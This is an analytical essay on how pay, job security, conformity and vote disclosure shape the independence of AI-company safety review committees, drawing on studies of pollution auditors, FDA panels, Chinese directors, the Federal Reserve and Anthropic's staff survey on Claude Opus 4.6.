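| Particle readings just under the limit, as auditors reported them | 73% | 39% |
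| Particle readings just under the limit, as engineers measured them | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors in the reformed system still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the reform probably didn't just attract more honest auditors. This also counts against the idea that people become honest once they earn enough, because the extra income would have made a firm more honest at every factory it audited. New incentives removed most of the bias in Gujarat, although psychologists had argued that auditors who are deeply involved with a client cannot be impartial even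 if they try.

The factories then cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group. Nearly all of the reduction was at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The 0.21 estimate is somewhat fragile because a few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

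The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed, though there are some hints. Auditors' pollution readings in the reformed group rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when accuracy began to affect their fees. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked also became more accurate at factories still under the old system, presumably because they realised that someone might check there too. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

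They also argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory could still bribe an assigned auditor if there were no checks, and an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency if assignment weren't random. This suggests that a company won't fix its review committee by raising salaries alone, or by only paying its members from another department's budget.

The published rules for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) include none of the four features. In an AI version of the Gujarat reform, an outside body would assign the reviewers, pay them from a fund that all the companies contribute to, and rerun a random share of the safety tests.

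Paying for accuracy would probably work best for the staff who run the tests. It would be fairly easy to do because a test can be repeated, just as an engineer can measure a factory's waste water again ten days later. It would be much harder for the committee that interprets the results, because nobody can look up whether a model really was too dangerous to release. Gujarat's auditors were also making up numbers, which is a cruder failure than giving a borderline model the benefit of the doubt.

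### Drug advisers with one client or several

Drug advisory panels are closer to a risk review committee because their members make judgements. The FDA asks panels of outside experts whether a drug is safe and effective enough, and many of those experts have earned money from drug companies. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011.

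Members with a financial tie only to the company behind the drug were more likely to vote for it than members with no ties. The odds ratio was 1.49, so if a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting in favour, a member with this tie had about a 60% chance. For members who served on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds ratio was 4.97, which would raise 50% to 83%. But members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with no ties. Their odds ratio was 1.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

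*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014) found that members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to vote for the sponsor than members with no financial ties.

A member with several clients can risk annoying one of them, and may harm one client by helping another. Companies may also compete to hire the most respected experts, who were independent-minded to begin with. The data do not distinguish between these explanations. They also don't prove that money changed anyone's vote, because a doctor who already believes in a drug is more likely to join its maker's advisory board.

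Two earlier studies, including one that the FDA commissioned in 2009, found no significant relationship between members' financial conflicts and their votes, though Pham-Kanter had much more data. A later literature review, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, calls the evidence on members' votes mixed. The pattern was much more consistent among members of the public who spoke at the meetings, with the odds of favourable testimony three to six times higher for those with financial conflicts. This is consistent with a formal role restraining people somewhat, but speakers also choose to attend, and some companies may help their supporters to do so.

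An AI company's employees resemble the advisers with a single client, except that most of their income comes from the company. By analogy, consultants who also work for the company's rivals might be less biased reviewers. But the company would be reluctant to show them its secrets, and they may still lean towards the industry as a whole.

Payment can also come after the vote. Reporters at the journal Science found that many of the doctors who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs between 2008 and 2014 later received money or research support from drug companies. The agency's safeguards do not cover such future ties. The payments might be rewards, but companies would want to hire leading specialists however they had voted. The equivalent for an AI reviewer is a promotion a year after a smooth launch, which no disclosure form would record.

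Members of institutional review boards (IRBs) have similar ties. Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed members of university IRBs for *Financial Relationships between Institutional Review Board Members and Industry* (2006). More than a third had some relationship with industry in the past year. About 15% said their board had reviewed a study sponsored by a company they had ties with, or by a competitor of one, and roughly a third of those members had not always abstained from voting. The survey shows that a rule against voting with a conflict of interest is not enough if members apply it to themselves, though it did not measure whether those members voted more leniently. A recusal rule would be useless on the SAG in any case, because every employee would have to recuse themselves.

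### What directors lose and gain by dissenting

China requires listed companies to disclose directors' dissent, which also lets researchers follow what happens to the dissenters. Jiang, Wan and Zhao, in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (2016), found 859 proposals between 2004 and 2012 on which at least one independent director voted no or abstained. About 6% of independent directors did so at least once.

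Directors who dissented were less likely to keep their seats at the company. Companies reappointed 44.6% of them, compared with 55.6% of the colleagues who had voted on the same proposals. Dissenters were also more likely to leave before their terms ended (10.7% against 7.1%). The increase in early departures was significant only among directors with little public reputation, so well-known directors could object more safely.

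Directors seem to have anticipated this. Chinese independent directors can serve at most two terms at a company. Those in their first term, who still needed reappointment, were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than second-term colleagues voting on the same proposal. Experience in the industry did not explain the difference. Lawyers dissented most often and heads of other companies least often.

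Dissent benefited directors outside the company. Over the next three years, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats on other boards than colleagues who had served on the same board. When regulators punished a company, they also penalized about 44% of its independent directors, but a director who had dissented had an estimated 31% chance of a penalty.

Roughly, a dissenter was 11 percentage points less likely to keep the seat but gained about a seventh of a seat elsewhere, so the loss and the gain were nearly equal. The gain is disputed, however. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* finds that vigilant directors were not rewarded in the Chinese job market, perhaps because companies prefer lax ones.

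These directors had little money at risk, since their fees averaged under $7,000 a year and most had another career. They still rarely dissented, which suggests that the amount at stake is a poor guide to how often people object. Reluctance to offend the person who gave them the seat may have mattered more, and many proposals were probably sound. The companies also went ahead with 92% of the proposals that drew dissent, so objectors knew they would probably lose the vote.

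The rewards for dissent depended on publicity. News coverage of a company jumped when it disclosed a dissenting vote, and its share price fell by an average of 2% to 2.6% around the announcement. Other companies and the regulator could see who had objected and, later, who had been right. A SAG member who objects to a model gets no such publicity. The boss may know about the objection, but a future employer does not, and the member cannot mention it in a job interview without revealing confidential information. So the member faces roughly the same risks inside the company as a Chinese director, with far less prospect of a reward outside it.

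A company could correct some of this imbalance itself by promising not to dismiss or demote reviewers for their verdicts, and by publishing their objections a year or two later with their consent. A reviewer who had warned of a real danger would then have a public record of the warning.

### Equity and exit agreements at AI companies

No AI company has published what its reviewers earn or how much of their pay is equity. The best available figure is a workforce-wide average from the Wall Street Journal, which reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay came to about $1.5 million per employee. A 10% change in the share price would change the value of one year's average grant by about $150,000, and long-serving staff hold several years of grants.

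Individual cases vary widely around that average, and a few weeks' delay may barely affect a company's value. The incentive from equity should therefore be weak for a minor update and strong for a flagship model that the next funding round depends on.

Equity can also make it expensive to leave. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former researcher who later spoke about the Bing tests, had refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

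Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have been in the documents. Within days OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company.

The agreements applied to people who left, so they did not penalise a committee vote, but they weakened an objector's last resort, which is to resign and explain why in public. Threatening this gives a reviewer some power over leadership, but much less if the explanation would cost the reviewer a million dollars. The agreements would also have stopped outsiders from learning who had objected, and dissent was worthwhile for some Chinese directors because outsiders did learn this.

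OpenAI withdrew the terms after they became public, so current reviewers should not face them, though staff may still remember them. Employees who are dismissed can still lose equity they have not yet earned, as is normal in the technology industry. If OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares, former employees will be able to sell without the company's help, which will make leaving easier. Those who stay will see the share price react to delays.

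### The firings of October 2026

OpenAI had already fired staff in a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety, said publicly that a major reason for his firing was a memo about the company's security he had shared with board members. On 1 October 2026 the press reported that OpenAI had fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The two sides disagree about nearly everything in that case.

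OpenAI maintains that an investigation found the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

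The three gave different accounts of why they were fired. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face incident. He said the company told him, verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She said she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

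Korbak and colleagues wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies that the rules on the METR investigation were still changing while they worked on it. They also denied leaking a story about less monitorable models to the press, and pointed out that the story had undermined their own work. They argued that if people can be dismissed for conduct that was normal a month earlier, everyone at the company has to guess what is allowed.

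Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company has good reasons to protect secret designs and an executive's email, and it often cannot discuss a dismissal in detail. But because OpenAI refused to give specifics, its remaining staff cannot know which behaviour to avoid, and cautious people may avoid more than the company intended.

The law gives limited protection to employees who raise concerns. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI explains that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a matter inside their company, but not those who go to private outside groups. Bullock thought disclosures to those groups probably should not be protected, and withheld judgement on the firings. A SAG member who objects in a meeting is therefore on safer legal ground than an employee who sends documents to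 METR, but would find it difficult to prove that a missed promotion was retaliation.

Neither side has linked the dismissals to a verdict on a model, so they are not evidence that OpenAI punishes reviewers for objecting. They can still make objecting seem riskier to reviewers. The fixed-fee reviewer from the earlier example would lose $600,000 over three years if dismissed. If that reviewer comes to think an objection carries a 5% risk of dismissal rather than 1%, the expected loss rises from $6,000 to $30,000, even if the reviewer has misunderstood why the three lost their jobs.

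People were still willing to describe staff doubts to Axios in late November, which is some evidence that the chill was not complete. But people who no longer feel safe objecting in front of a manager may talk to a reporter in confidence instead.

The firings may do more damage to outside checking than to the committee's own discussions. In Gujarat, auditors became more honest partly because independent engineers repeated their readings. METR does something similar for OpenAI, and in September Altman promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Evaluators still need staff to explain what a test measured and where it might have gone wrong. Staff who think a frank conversation with METR could end their careers will keep their answers short, and the SAG will then have less independent evidence for checking the company's own reports.

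## Do people object less when their vote has their name on it?

Reviewers who fear for their jobs could object safely if their votes were secret. But people also go along with groups that have no power over them, so fear of the boss cannot fully explain why reviewers stay silent. Psychologists have studied this conformity since the 1950s, at first by asking students questions with obvious answers.

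### Asch's lines

Solomon Asch told students that they were taking an eyesight test. Each student joined a group of six to eight others, who all worked for Asch. The experimenter showed them one line beside three lines of different lengths, and each person in turn said aloud which of the three matched it. The student answered last or next to last. The others answered correctly at first, but in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer.

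| Arrangement | Wrong answers in those rounds |
|---|---|
| Student judges the lines alone | Under 1% |
| Student answers aloud, against a unanimous group | 37% |
| One other person gives the right answer | 5% to 10% |
| Student hears the group, then writes the answer privately | About 12% |

The 37% is an average over 123 students who differed a great deal. About a quarter of them never gave in.

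Answering in private prevented about two thirds of the errors, and having a single ally prevented at least as many. The errors students still made in private are harder to explain, because those students had nothing to fear from the group and could see the lines for themselves.

Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard tested this in 1955. Some of their subjects sat face to face, as in Asch's study. Others answered by pressing buttons in separate booths and believed that nobody could tell whose answer was whose. In the 24 rounds where the majority gave a wrong answer, subjects made an average of about seven errors face to face and about six in the booths. Anonymity reduced errors much less than it had in Asch's study.

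A third set of subjects also sat in booths, but Deutsch and Gerard promised theatre tickets to the groups that made the fewest mistakes. These subjects made about 12 errors, twice as many as the other subjects in booths, although the prize was for accuracy. They apparently felt they owed it to their group not to disagree. Colleagues who have worked for months toward the same launch may well feel a similar obligation, which a secret ballot would not remove. Subjects who wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's made far fewer errors, even if they expected to throw the paper away.

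In a 1996 review, Rod Bond and Peter Smith collected 133 studies of this kind from 17 countries. Conformity in American studies had declined since the 1950s, and it was higher in more collectivist cultures. In the 44 studies that followed Asch's design most closely, the average error rate was 25%.

A more recent test suggests that the effect persists. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) recruited 210 people on the University of Bern campus and put each of them in a room with five confederates. A randomly chosen half earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Their error rate was 25%, compared with 33% for the others. The reward was very small, so the experiment cannot show what a large one would do.

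Money may even increase conformity when the question is hard. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues in which 90 people had to identify a man they had seen briefly. A chance to win $20 for accuracy cut conformity by about half when the task was easy, but raised it when the task was difficult. The reason may be that people who badly want to be right, but are unsure, treat other people's answers as evidence. Judging whether a new model is too dangerous to release is hard and the stakes are high, so reviewers who care about the answer could be more inclined than students matching lines to follow their colleagues.

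The Bern subjects also answered five political questions with no correct answer. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of the subjects agreed, compared with 29% when the confederates said the opposite. The difference averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions. The confederates swayed people toward both "yes" and "no". The subjects were students among strangers, and many had probably never thought much about the power of the employers' association. A specialist who has spent a week reading a safeguards report should be harder to sway.

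### Persuaded, or keeping quiet

A member who gives in to a group may have changed their mind, or may still disagree but not want to say so. A secret ballot helps only in the second case, since a member who has changed their mind will vote the same way in private.

Asch interviewed the students in his experiments afterwards. Some had started to doubt their own eyes, while others knew the group was wrong but did not want to stand out. As *The effects of social feedback on private opinions* points out, the reasons they gave limit what we can learn from the experiments about how opinions change.

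Political experiments suggest that some of the change is real. In the 1950s, Richard Crutchfield asked people whether a society may suspend free speech whenever it feels threatened. Only 19% of those who answered on their own agreed, compared with 58% of those who first saw others agree, although the answers were anonymous. The samples were small (40 and 50 people). *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) cites a later study in which people's political attitudes stayed changed after a group unanimously disagreed with them.

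Mallinson and Hatemi's experiment had 58 participants and used a local political issue. Franzen and Mader report that 38% of those who discussed the issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only read information contradicting their view. Social pressure could explain some of that difference. But people in a discussion also hear arguments and can ask questions, and committees meet so that members can change their minds for those reasons.

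It can be rational to follow other people's votes without hearing their arguments. Suppose that a model is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and that each member's own reading of the evidence is right 80% of the time. Three members have voted to approve. If they judged independently, each vote multiplies the odds of safety by four, giving 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. A fourth member whose own reading points to danger should divide those odds by four. That still leaves odds of 16 to 1 that the model is safe, so the fourth member can honestly vote to approve it.

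The record shows four approvals and no doubts, so the committee has lost a piece of evidence. The fourth member may also be wrong about the odds. If the second and third members copied the first, their votes added no information and the true odds are even. A member who hears only "approve, approve, approve" cannot tell whether the earlier members copied or judged for themselves. This is called herding, and it can happen even when every member is brave and honest, as long as they vote in turn.

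### Drug panels before and after 2007

Members of the FDA's drug advisory panels used to vote in turn, each announcing and explaining their vote before the next person spoke. In 1999, the chair of a panel on the painkiller Vioxx asked Dr Katona to start. Katona replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

The FDA changed how its advisory committees vote in the summer of 2007. Since then, members have all voted at once, first by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons. Each member then states their vote for the record and can explain it. Urfalino and Costa (2010) describe the background in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees*. In 2005 a panel had narrowly favoured letting Vioxx back on the market, and the New York Times found that ten of the panel's 32 members had financial ties to drug companies. Critics suspected that members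 who followed one another were helping the industry. The FDA's official reason for the reform was that early votes might influence later ones.

Secret ballots would have stopped that too, but Urfalino and Costa found no sign that anyone, including the agency's critics, had seriously considered them. The FDA thought them unsuitable because each member's opinion "should be clearly understood and identified with that expert". It chose a procedure in which votes are secret while members are voting and public immediately afterwards. According to a passage quoted by Econsalut (2016), a health economics blog, this procedure dates back to Dominican monasteries in the thirteenth century.

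In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2021) used the reform to estimate how much members had herded, with data on 10,466 votes across 813 questions. The simultaneous votes showed how members judged when they could not see each other's votes. Newham and Midjord then checked whether the order of votes under the old rule fitted that pattern or whether members were drifting toward the votes already cast.

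They estimate that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, and that about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, meaning the member would have voted the other way without hearing the others. On a panel of 11, that is about one vote per question. The percentage is much lower than half because earlier votes usually agreed with the member's own judgement. Temporary members were more likely to be influenced than regular ones (55% compared with 38%), and patients' representatives were the least likely. Each member's own accuracy was estimated at 80%, as in the example above.

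These estimates depend on a model in which members only want to vote for the right answer. Others think that members also want to fit in. In *Sequential Voting, Deliberation, and Conformity*, Saab uses the same panels to argue that the wish to conform can override experts' own information. Voting records alone can hardly settle this, since members who have learned something and members who are embarrassed to disagree cast the same vote.

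The largest study of the reform, *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, covers 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016 and also looks at what members said and what happened to the drugs.

| | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a unanimous vote | 45% | 26% |
| New drugs that the panel recommended | 67% (78 of 116) | 72% (155 of 215) |
| Approved drugs later withdrawn | 9% (6 of 70) | 3% (5 of 145) |
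| Drugs approved without a boxed warning that later needed one | 33% (14 of 43) | 9% (6 of 68) |

A boxed warning is the FDA's most serious safety warning. The last two rows count only drugs the panel recommended, so each later withdrawal or new warning suggests the panel missed something.

The researchers expected simultaneous voting to change the discussion as well as the vote. Members who will hear their colleagues' votes before casting their own can stay passive in the discussion, but if everyone votes at once, they have to find out beforehand what the others know. After the reform, the share of questions that members put to one another rose from 8% to about 10%, speaking time became more equal, and the discussions covered a wider range of topics. That wider range statistically accounts for about half of the fall in unanimity, so herding may have been a smaller problem than passive discussion.

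All the panels changed at the same time, so there is no comparison group. The FDA also tightened its rules on conflicts of interest in those years. There has been less time for problems to appear with drugs approved later, and after adjusting for this, only the drop in new boxed warnings is statistically clear. Still, the results held up when the researchers looked only at the three years on either side of the change and when they compared meetings with the same chair.

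The reform did not make the panels stricter. They recommended slightly more drugs than before, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Newham and Midjord found a small drop in favourable votes, from 66% to 61%, in a sample that also includes votes on narrower questions, such as whether a drug works. Neither result supports the critics' view that voting in turn had strongly favoured the industry. The panels seem to have become better at telling good drugs from bad ones, which need not change the approval rate.

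Votes carried names both before and after the reform, so it does not test the effect of naming them. It does show that unanimity can fall by nearly half while everyone still knows who voted for what. A drawback of the reform was that it abolished the spoken vote, which left members plenty of room to express themselves. Urfalino and Costa (2015), in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, think that people have underestimated the effect of this loss. A reviewer of an AI model may want to answer "yes, if the monitoring works", which a button does not allow.

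Like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the panels give non-binding advice. The FDA followed 97% of their unanimous recommendations but 82% of those backed by only a majority, so a few objectors can matter even when they lose the vote. But panel members are outsiders who leave when the meeting ends. The researchers suspect that disagreeing is harder in a permanent committee inside an organisation, where members have superiors and must keep working together, and that the voting procedure may matter more there. This is plausible, but their data included no such committee.

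### The central bank's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, is closer to a committee of colleagues. Its 19 members meet eight times a year, and 12 of them vote at a time. Staff had recorded the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that the archives held nearly verbatim transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish past transcripts, and then future ones, after a five-year delay.

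Votes on the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee were already public by name before 1993. From then on, members also had to expect people to read what they said in the discussion. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publishing the discussions would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

In a 2008 study of 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997, Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposals less often once they knew about the transcripts. Formal votes would have revealed little, because they were nearly always unanimous or close to it, even when members had disagreed in the discussion.

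Greenspan was also becoming more established in those years and the economy was changing, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) therefore compared newer members with experienced ones in the same meetings. Newcomers still have a reputation to make, so they should react more strongly to publicity. The researchers used software to sort the words spoken in 149 meetings into topics.

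Each meeting had two main discussions. In the first, members gave reports on the economy that they had had weeks to prepare. After 1993, newer members used more numbers and covered more topics in these reports than before, relative to their experienced colleagues. In the second, Greenspan said which policy he preferred and the others responded. Here the newer members spoke less often, kept to fewer topics and used less language of disagreement. Publicity seems to have made newer members both prepare more and conform more.

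To find out which effect was stronger, Hansen and colleagues measured how much other members later took up the topics a speaker had raised. Newer members became more influential after 1993, particularly with Greenspan. The researchers conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. That is encouraging, although this measure of influence doesn't test whether a speaker was right.

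Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) tried to measure accuracy directly in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, using a statistical model of the committee's deliberations from 1970 to 2008. They also find that transparency reduced dissent on average, but they estimate that it made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, with better results in recessions and worse ones in booms. The main reason is that members wanted to look unbiased. A member who always favoured low interest rates had to restrain that habit once outsiders could read the arguments.

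The estimate relies on many assumptions about what members knew and wanted, but it is still a useful warning against assuming that a fall in objections is a loss, since some of the objections that disappear may have been bad ones. A reviewer who opposes every AI model out of general unease, or favors every model because they own a lot of shares, might also argue more carefully if outsiders would one day read the transcript.

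Publicity may also lead people to voice disagreement privately before the meeting. A former governor recalled that Greenspan used to visit the other governors the week before and tell them which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues checked whether such talks explained their results by looking only at the presidents of the regional banks, who worked in other cities and had fewer chances to talk privately. The effects were stronger in that group, so the talks are probably not the explanation. At an AI company, nearly everyone on a review committee could easily talk in private before a meeting.

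### Wanting to look competent

An audience can change how a member votes, even if the member doesn't fear punishment. In *On Committees of Experts*, Visser and Swank (2005) model a committee whose members care about the decision but also want outsiders to think they are competent. Visser and Swank assume that competent people tend to agree because they tend to be right.

In a simple version with two members, each member is either sharp and always right, or a guesser who is right half the time. Nobody knows who is which, including the members themselves. Let *q* be the chance that a member is sharp. Two sharp members always agree, and any other pair agrees half the time. An outsider who learns only whether the two agreed should then use Bayes' rule to update the chance that each of them is sharp:

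After agreement: *q*(1 + *q*) / (1 + *q*²)

After disagreement: *q* / (1 + *q*)

If *q* is one half, agreement raises each member's reputation from 50% to 60%, and disagreement lowers it to 33%. Unless the truth comes out, the member who was right loses as much reputation as the one who was wrong. Both therefore want to settle their differences in private and agree in public.

Suppose the company launches a model unless both committee members think it is too dangerous. If the committee stops a model, outsiders know that both members saw a danger, and they put each member's chance of being sharp at 60%. If the model is launched, outsiders can't tell whether both members thought it was safe or they disagreed, so they put the chance at 45%. Because stopping a model looks more impressive, two members who disagree, and who care enough about their reputations, might agree to stop a model that they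 would otherwise have let through.

In this model, concern for reputation pushes members away from the default, because only a committee that seems sure of itself departs from it. If the company held every model back unless both members thought it safe, concern for reputation would favour launching. The result changes if outsiders believe that members who vote together actually agree. They then give 60% for agreement of either kind, so two members who disagree can vote together for the default without harming their reputations, and nobody outside would learn that one of them had doubts.

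Members who know their own ability have different incentives. In Levy's model (see the earlier discussion of voting rules), they vote against the prior view more often when outsiders can see their votes, because doing so can make them look like experts.

*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, by Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes, combines private knowledge of one's ability with discussion before the vote, and tests the resulting model in a laboratory. The status quo stays unless both members of a two-person committee vote for change. Able members know the right answer, while less able members have a hint that is right with probability *σ*. The chance that a member is able is now *q*. The members take a straw poll, in which they can tell each other how sure they are, and then vote. An observer later learns the right answer and judges how able each member is, and members earn more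 the abler the observer thinks they are.

If the observer sees only the final decision, members have good reason to be frank. A less able member admits to being unsure and follows a better-informed colleague. If the observer sees everything, nobody will admit to being unsure. Less able members also stick to their first answer even after realising it is probably wrong, because an able member would never need to switch. Being watched makes them stubborn, a different failing from the one in Asch's study.

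| Type of mistake | Observer sees only the decision | Observer sees everything | Example with *q* = 0.5 and *σ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing when the status quo was right | (1 − *q*)²(1 − *σ*) | (1 − *q*)²(1 − *σ*)² | 10% falls to 4% |
| Keeping the status quo when change was right | (1 − *q*)²(1 − *σ*) | 1 − (*q* + (1 − *q*)*σ*)² | 10% rises to 36% |

When a change requires unanimity, stubborn members rarely reach it, so watching them protects the status quo. Dangerous models would therefore get through more often if a company needed every reviewer's consent to stop a launch, but less often if it needed every reviewer's consent to launch. In Levy's model, it is secrecy that favours the status quo, so there is no general theoretical rule for whether an audience makes a committee more or less likely to choose change.

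The laboratory subjects behaved much as Fehrler and Hughes predicted in the two extreme cases, and committees made more mistakes when the observer saw everything. But subjects being watched were more truthful with each other than the model implied, perhaps because they disliked lying.

In a third arrangement, the observer saw how each person had voted but not what they had said to each other. The model predicted that members would be as frank as under secrecy and make no more mistakes, but they made about as many mistakes as when the observer saw everything. This arrangement is the closest to a review committee that deliberates in private and then gives its chief executive a list of who voted for what, so its result is the strongest laboratory evidence against named votes. However, the observer in the experiment always learned the right answer, and an AI company's leadership may not.

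### Who is watching

Asch's students had an audience of strangers in the same room, while the central bankers were also thinking of people who might read the transcript five years later. It helps to separate four audiences: fellow members, the boss, the public, and posterity, meaning anyone who judges the decision once its results are known.

| Audience | Main effect in the evidence | Does OpenAI's SAG face it? |
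|---|---|---|
| Fellow members | Some people follow the group, out of embarrassment or because they learn from it | Almost certainly, if it discusses models in a meeting |
| The boss | People hesitate to oppose the boss's known preference | Probably, through the chair; no published rule keeps names from leadership |
| The public | Members prepare more, restrain their biases and disagree less openly | No |
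| Posterity | Members fear blame for a decision that turns out badly | Only weakly, since no published rule requires a record of who objected |

Most of the evidence on how bosses affect dissent comes from outside the laboratory. Hansen and colleagues quote a former president of the St Louis Federal Reserve, who thought that a young president with "a family to feed" would be more moderate in opposing the governors in Washington. Chinese directors dissented less while they still needed reappointment. Anthropic questioned staff whose survey answers implied danger, so someone there evidently knew who had given which answers.

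Fear of being blamed later can make a committee too cautious. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* (Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, 2013) models experts who suffer if they personally voted for a drug that turns out to be deadly. A "yes" vote exposes them to that risk whether or not it decides the outcome, but it benefits patients only if it is decisive. Suppose a member is 90% sure that a drug is good, values a correct approval at 1, and expects to lose 1 if they vote yes and the drug proves deadly. A "yes" then carries an expected penalty of 0.1. If the vote has a 28% chance of being decisive, its expected benefit is 0.28 × 0.9, or about 0.25, so the member votes yes. In a committee so large that the chance is only 5%, the expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, so the member votes no on a drug that is probably good.

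Reviewers face this pressure to refuse only if their names are on their votes and someone will later check how they voted. An AI company's reviewers face much less of it than a drug panel does. If a model causes a disaster, the public will blame the company and its chief executive, and will probably never learn how a particular SAG member judged. But the reviewers' colleagues and superiors notice a delay immediately.

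Urfalino and Costa recount that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1791 that votes should normally be open, because public opinion keeps voters honest. He made an exception where openness would put the voter at the mercy of some particular interest. A drug panel that votes on the public record fits Bentham's rule, while a committee whose votes only the company can see fits the exception. Secrecy also has to be compulsory, because if members may reveal their votes, a manager can ask them to, and refusing more or less reveals how they voted.

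The evidence on audiences fits a pull toward the expected answer much better than a pull toward "yes". In Bern, the confederates moved people toward whichever answer they gave. The drug panels recommended about as many drugs after they stopped voting in turn as before, and the central bankers became less willing to contradict Greenspan, whatever he wanted.

Reviewers at an AI company are often expected to favor launching, since the company has spent heavily on the model and may have a release date in mind. But after a run of embarrassing incidents, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a reviewer might find it awkward to be the one arguing for release.

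In a secret ballot, the seven-member committee from the earlier example would approve 71% of models if each member objected with probability 0.4. Suppose members vote by name instead, and two fifths of those who disagree with leadership give in. If leadership wants to launch, each member objects with probability 0.24, and the committee approves 94% of models. If leadership wants to wait, each member objects with probability 0.64, and the committee approves 22%.

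With these invented numbers, named votes raise the overall approval rate only if leadership wants to launch more than about 68% of the models it sends for review. If leadership wanted to launch 90% of them, reviewers would approve about 87%, 16 percentage points more than they privately thought safe. If it wanted to launch half, they would approve 58%, fewer than they privately thought safe. In both cases, leadership would learn less about the models than it would from a secret ballot, because the votes would partly reflect its own opinion.

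## What happened when Anthropic questioned staff whose answers implied danger

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, five of its staff gave survey answers suggesting that the model was at or near a capability threshold. Anthropic contacted all five and afterwards counted none of them as holding that view. Although this was a survey rather than a committee vote, it is a rare documented case of an AI company following up with individual employees about answers that implied danger.

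### Sixteen staff and a threshold

A model would reach the threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company worried that such a model might speed up AI research so much that its safety work could not keep pace.

Anthropic had built tests to show that its models were still below that level, but Opus 4.6 did too well on most of them, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In one test, the model had to make code run faster. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. Opus 4.6 achieved 190-fold with the usual scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) and 427-fold with experimental scaffolding.

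The company therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether three months of better scaffolding and tools would give Opus 4.6 a more than even chance of being a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, so this time the company included people from general research channels and infrastructure jobs. It did not decide in advance how many "yes" answers would mean the model had crossed the threshold.

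| Answer | At first | After Anthropic's follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (under 50%) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely with three months of improvements | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| Never directly answered | 0 | 1 |

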